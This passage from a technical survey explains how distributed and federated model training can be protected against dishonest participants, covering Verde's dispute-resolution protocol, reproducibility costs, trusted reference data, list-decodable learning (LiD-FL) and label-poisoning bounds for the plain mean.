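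### Settling disputes

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that finds even a single false step, provided at least one trainer is honest. A client gives the same training program to two or more trainers and accepts the result if they all agree. If they disagree, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong.

Suppose two trainers disagree after 8,000 steps. They compare hashes of their models at 20 points, 400 steps apart, and find the first interval in which they diverged. They rerun that interval and compare hashes every 20 steps, then rerun the 20 disputed steps and compare after each one. They now agree on the model before a certain step but not on the model after it.

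A training step is a long list of operations, such as matrix multiplications. The trainers compare hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs until they find the first operation where the hashes differ. If they disagree about the inputs or about which operation comes next, the referee can settle the dispute from the records. Otherwise it recomputes that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

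DRACO needs 2f + 1 copies because its server can only count votes. If a referee can check the disputed operation, f + 1 copies are enough, and one honest trainer can secure the correct result however many others lie. If every trainer is dishonest, however, the client ends up with a false result. Cryptographic proofs would not need any honest trainers, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

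#### When honest machines disagree

The protocol also requires honest trainers to get results that match to the last bit. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the answer. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different graphics processors add in different orders, and a referee would mistake the difference for a lie.

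Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that fixes the order. With it, training a language model with about a billion parameters took 67% longer on a data-centre processor and 374% longer on an older one with less memory. Two trainers using data-centre processors therefore need about 3.3 times the processor time of one ordinary run. The trainers must also store checkpoints, which takes a few hundred gigabytes for a model with eight billion parameters.

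The library supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single graphics processor, and Arun and colleagues leave training across several processors to future work. The library could not yet settle a dispute in the Covenant run, because every participant used at least eight graphics processors.

*TAO* (2025) allows each operation a small error instead of requiring exact reproducibility. The trainers again narrow the dispute to one operation, and the referee checks whether the difference exceeds a mathematical bound on rounding errors. Where this bound is too loose, a committee votes, using limits measured on real hardware. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that compares the two approaches, ordinary rounding differences between devices are predictable enough to measure in advance. However, the measurements come from running finished models. In training, small errors within the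 tolerance could accumulate over thousands of steps. The operator also has to trust the committee.

#### Models split across machines

A very large model may not fit on one participant's machine, so each participant holds only some of its layers and passes intermediate results to the next. Aggregation rules cannot compare these results in the usual way, because participants with different layers do different work. Checking the results by having a second worker repeat each computation would occupy half the workers, or 160 of 320 in an example from *SENTINEL* (2026).

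*SENTINEL* instead monitors the signals between layers and replaces those of suspicious workers with a running average. It requires a warm-up period in which all workers are honest, which is the same kind of assumption as GShield's safe rounds. *SENTINEL* argues that starting a run under controlled conditions is already common practice.

#### Correct work on bad data

Recomputation shows whether a participant followed its instructions. In Verde, the client specifies the starting model, the data and the training settings, and the referee can read all of them. If some of the client's photographs of cats are labelled "dog", every honest trainer will learn the wrong label and no dispute will arise.

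If participants bring their own data, a protocol of this kind could at most confirm that a participant computed a gradient from the data it claims to have. It cannot show, for example, that a hospital's records describe real patients. Even checking the gradient requires someone else to see the records.

### Trusted reference data

An operator can also test whether an update is useful instead of whether it is correct, as the validator in the Covenant run did. Lidin and colleagues also assigned each participant certain data. A participant received a negative score if its update lowered the loss more on a sample of other data than on a sample of its assigned data. This discouraged participants from copying each other's work. The validator tested only some participants in each round and kept a running ranking to smooth out the results.

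Such a test needs data that the server trusts. Let Q₀ be the loss on these data and γ the learning rate. The server can score an update u by

Q₀(θ) − Q₀(θ − γu),

which is the improvement from taking one step along it. An older method called Zeno uses the same idea. A good score does not prove that an update is harmless, however, because it can lower the loss on the tested examples and raise it on others.

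Another method, FLTrust, compares the directions of updates. According to *LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2025), the server computes its own update on a small clean data set and weights each participant's update by its cosine similarity to the server's. The cosine is 1 when two updates point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose the server also rescales every update to the length of its own and gives no weight to those with a negative cosine. Three honest participants send updates in exactly the server's direction, and seven attackers all send updates at an angle of 80° to it. Each honest participant gets a weight of 1 and each attacker a weight of 0.17. The combined step still makes 76% as much progress in the server's direction as an honest step, although 70% of the participants are attackers.

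Trusted data remove the need for an honest majority because the server can use them to decide which group to believe. In the earlier example with minima at 0, 0 and 10, the right answer was 0 or 5, depending on who was lying. A reference sample with its minimum near 5 would show that the right answer was 5.

The guarantee now depends on how well the reference data represent the honest participants. Suppose the gradient of Q₀ is always within ε of the gradient of the average honest loss. If the server follows only its own gradient, the earlier argument for gradient descent leaves a floor of ε² for the squared gradient, with any number of attackers. Honest participants may differ from each other by any amount, but the reference data must resemble their average. If the reference data include no patients like those of an unusual hospital, that hospital's updates may point away from the server's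 and get no weight.

Liu and colleagues object that a representative sample can be hard to collect, and that privacy may prevent the server from having one. A more basic difficulty is that a server with enough reference data to make ε small could train a good model alone. Participants are most useful when the server has few examples, but then its own gradient and the scores are noisy.

### Returning several models

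When half of the participants report losses minimized at 0 and the other half report losses minimized at D, no single answer is guaranteed to be right. But the server could return both 0 and D, and one of them would be right. This is the idea behind list-decodable learning, which outputs a short list containing at least one good model.

In LiD-FL, a method by Liu and colleagues, the server keeps a list of q models. In each round, it sends a random model from the list to a random participant for training and adds the trained model to the list. Everyone then votes for one of the q + 1 models, and the server discards the one with the fewest votes.

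If a fraction γ of the participants is honest, the list needs at least 1/γ models, rounded down. For example, if four of ten participants are honest, two models are enough. Suppose all four honest participants vote for the best of three candidates. For the server to discard it, the other two would need at least four votes each, but the attackers have only six votes in total. The server needs to know only a lower limit on γ.

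This argument requires the honest participants to agree on which model is best, so the convergence theorem still makes the strictest assumption about data, that everyone's examples come from the same distribution. Without this assumption, the vote can eliminate the best common model even when there are no attackers. Suppose two participants have the loss x²/2 and two have (x − 10)²/2, and the candidates are 0, 5 and 10. The best common model is 5, but the first two participants vote for 0 and the other two vote for 10, so 5 gets no votes and is removed from the list.

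LiD-FL thus replaces the honest majority and not the assumption about the data. Its theorem also requires smooth and strongly convex losses, gradient noise with a variance of at most σ², and participants who can usually estimate a model's loss to within η. With two models and 40% honest participants, each estimate must be that accurate with a probability above 94%. If the voting rarely fails, the expected excess loss of the best model on the list falls to about

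q(4Lη + σ²)/(2μγ),

where L and μ are the constants for smoothness and strong convexity. Training is slow, because progress is guaranteed only when the server picks the best model and an honest participant. This happens in one round in five with two models and 40% honest participants, and in one round in 25 with five models and 20%.

Liu and colleagues tested LiD-FL with 35 participants, 60% of them Byzantine, on handwritten letters and digits from a common distribution. With a small neural network, its lowest accuracy under six attacks was 71%, while none of the four other methods exceeded 1%. When the attackers voted at random for any model except the best one, LiD-FL's lowest accuracy was 60%. The other methods had no guarantee with 60% of participants Byzantine, so their failure was expected.

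These figures are for the best model on each list, as measured on the participants' test data, but someone still has to choose that model. A hospital can choose it using its own records, but a server without data cannot, because it would have to rely on the participants' votes and the attackers would vote too.

### Attackers who can only change labels

The last option is to assume a weaker attacker. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers participants who follow the protocol exactly but have false labels in their data. For example, some users of an email system might mark spam as legitimate to mislead a shared filter.

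Under such an attack, the plain mean can do better than the robust rules. In the earlier case with honest values 0, 0, 0 and 10 and a false 0, it returns 2, closer to the honest mean of 2.5 than the trimmed mean's 0. If a fraction δ of the participants have false labels, and their gradients are at most A away from the honest mean, they can move the plain mean by at most δA. Participants who can only change labels cannot make A arbitrarily large, as Byzantine participants could.

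Peng and colleagues proved such a limit for softmax regression, a simple classifier without hidden layers. If all inputs are non-negative, as pixel values are, A is at most 2√K times the length of the longest average input among the participants, where K is the number of classes. The bound does not depend on the labels, because a false label can only change how strongly an input counts for each class within fixed limits.

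For smooth losses and bounded sampling noise, the average squared gradient under the plain mean then falls to a floor of order δ²A². This theorem requires no limit on how much honest participants differ. It holds even when most participants have false labels, although the floor may be high in that case.

For robust rules, the floor depends instead on ξ, the largest distance between an honest gradient and the mean of the honest gradients. In softmax regression, A and ξ are of the same order when the data are so uneven that each class belongs to a single participant. The table compares the floors in that case as multiples of ξ², omitting constant factors.

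| Participants with false labels | Plain mean | Centred clipping | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.016 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.56 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.4 | 4 |

No algorithm that treats all participants alike can achieve a better order than the plain mean here. The comparison favors the trimmed mean, whose proved lower bound has a further factor that can be as large as the number of honest participants.

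The result reverses when honest participants have similar data, because ξ is then close to zero. The error of a robust rule falls almost to zero, while the error of the plain mean stays at about δA.

Peng and colleagues found this pattern when they trained classifiers for digits and small colour photographs with ten participants, one of whom had false labels. With evenly mixed data, the plain mean was clearly less accurate than the robust rules in softmax regression. When each participant held a single class, the mean was the most accurate rule, for both simple classifiers and neural networks. In that test the poisoned participant held the only examples of its class, so no rule could have learned that class correctly, and all of them were less accurate than training without an attack.

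*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) confirms that arbitrary messages can do more harm than false data. It studies generalisation error, the difference between a model's loss on unseen data and on its training examples, and proves that for some data distributions, a Byzantine attack can cause an error of a larger order than any poisoning of the training data can. The distributions were constructed for the proof, so the difference between the two attacks may be smaller on ordinary data.

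An operator who relies on the plain mean must be sure that attackers cannot send arbitrary vectors, because a single such vector can ruin the model. Recomputing the gradients would provide that certainty, but only if someone else may see the participants' data. If the data are private, the operator has to trust the participants' software instead, for example because a company installed it on machines it controls and the users can change only the labels.
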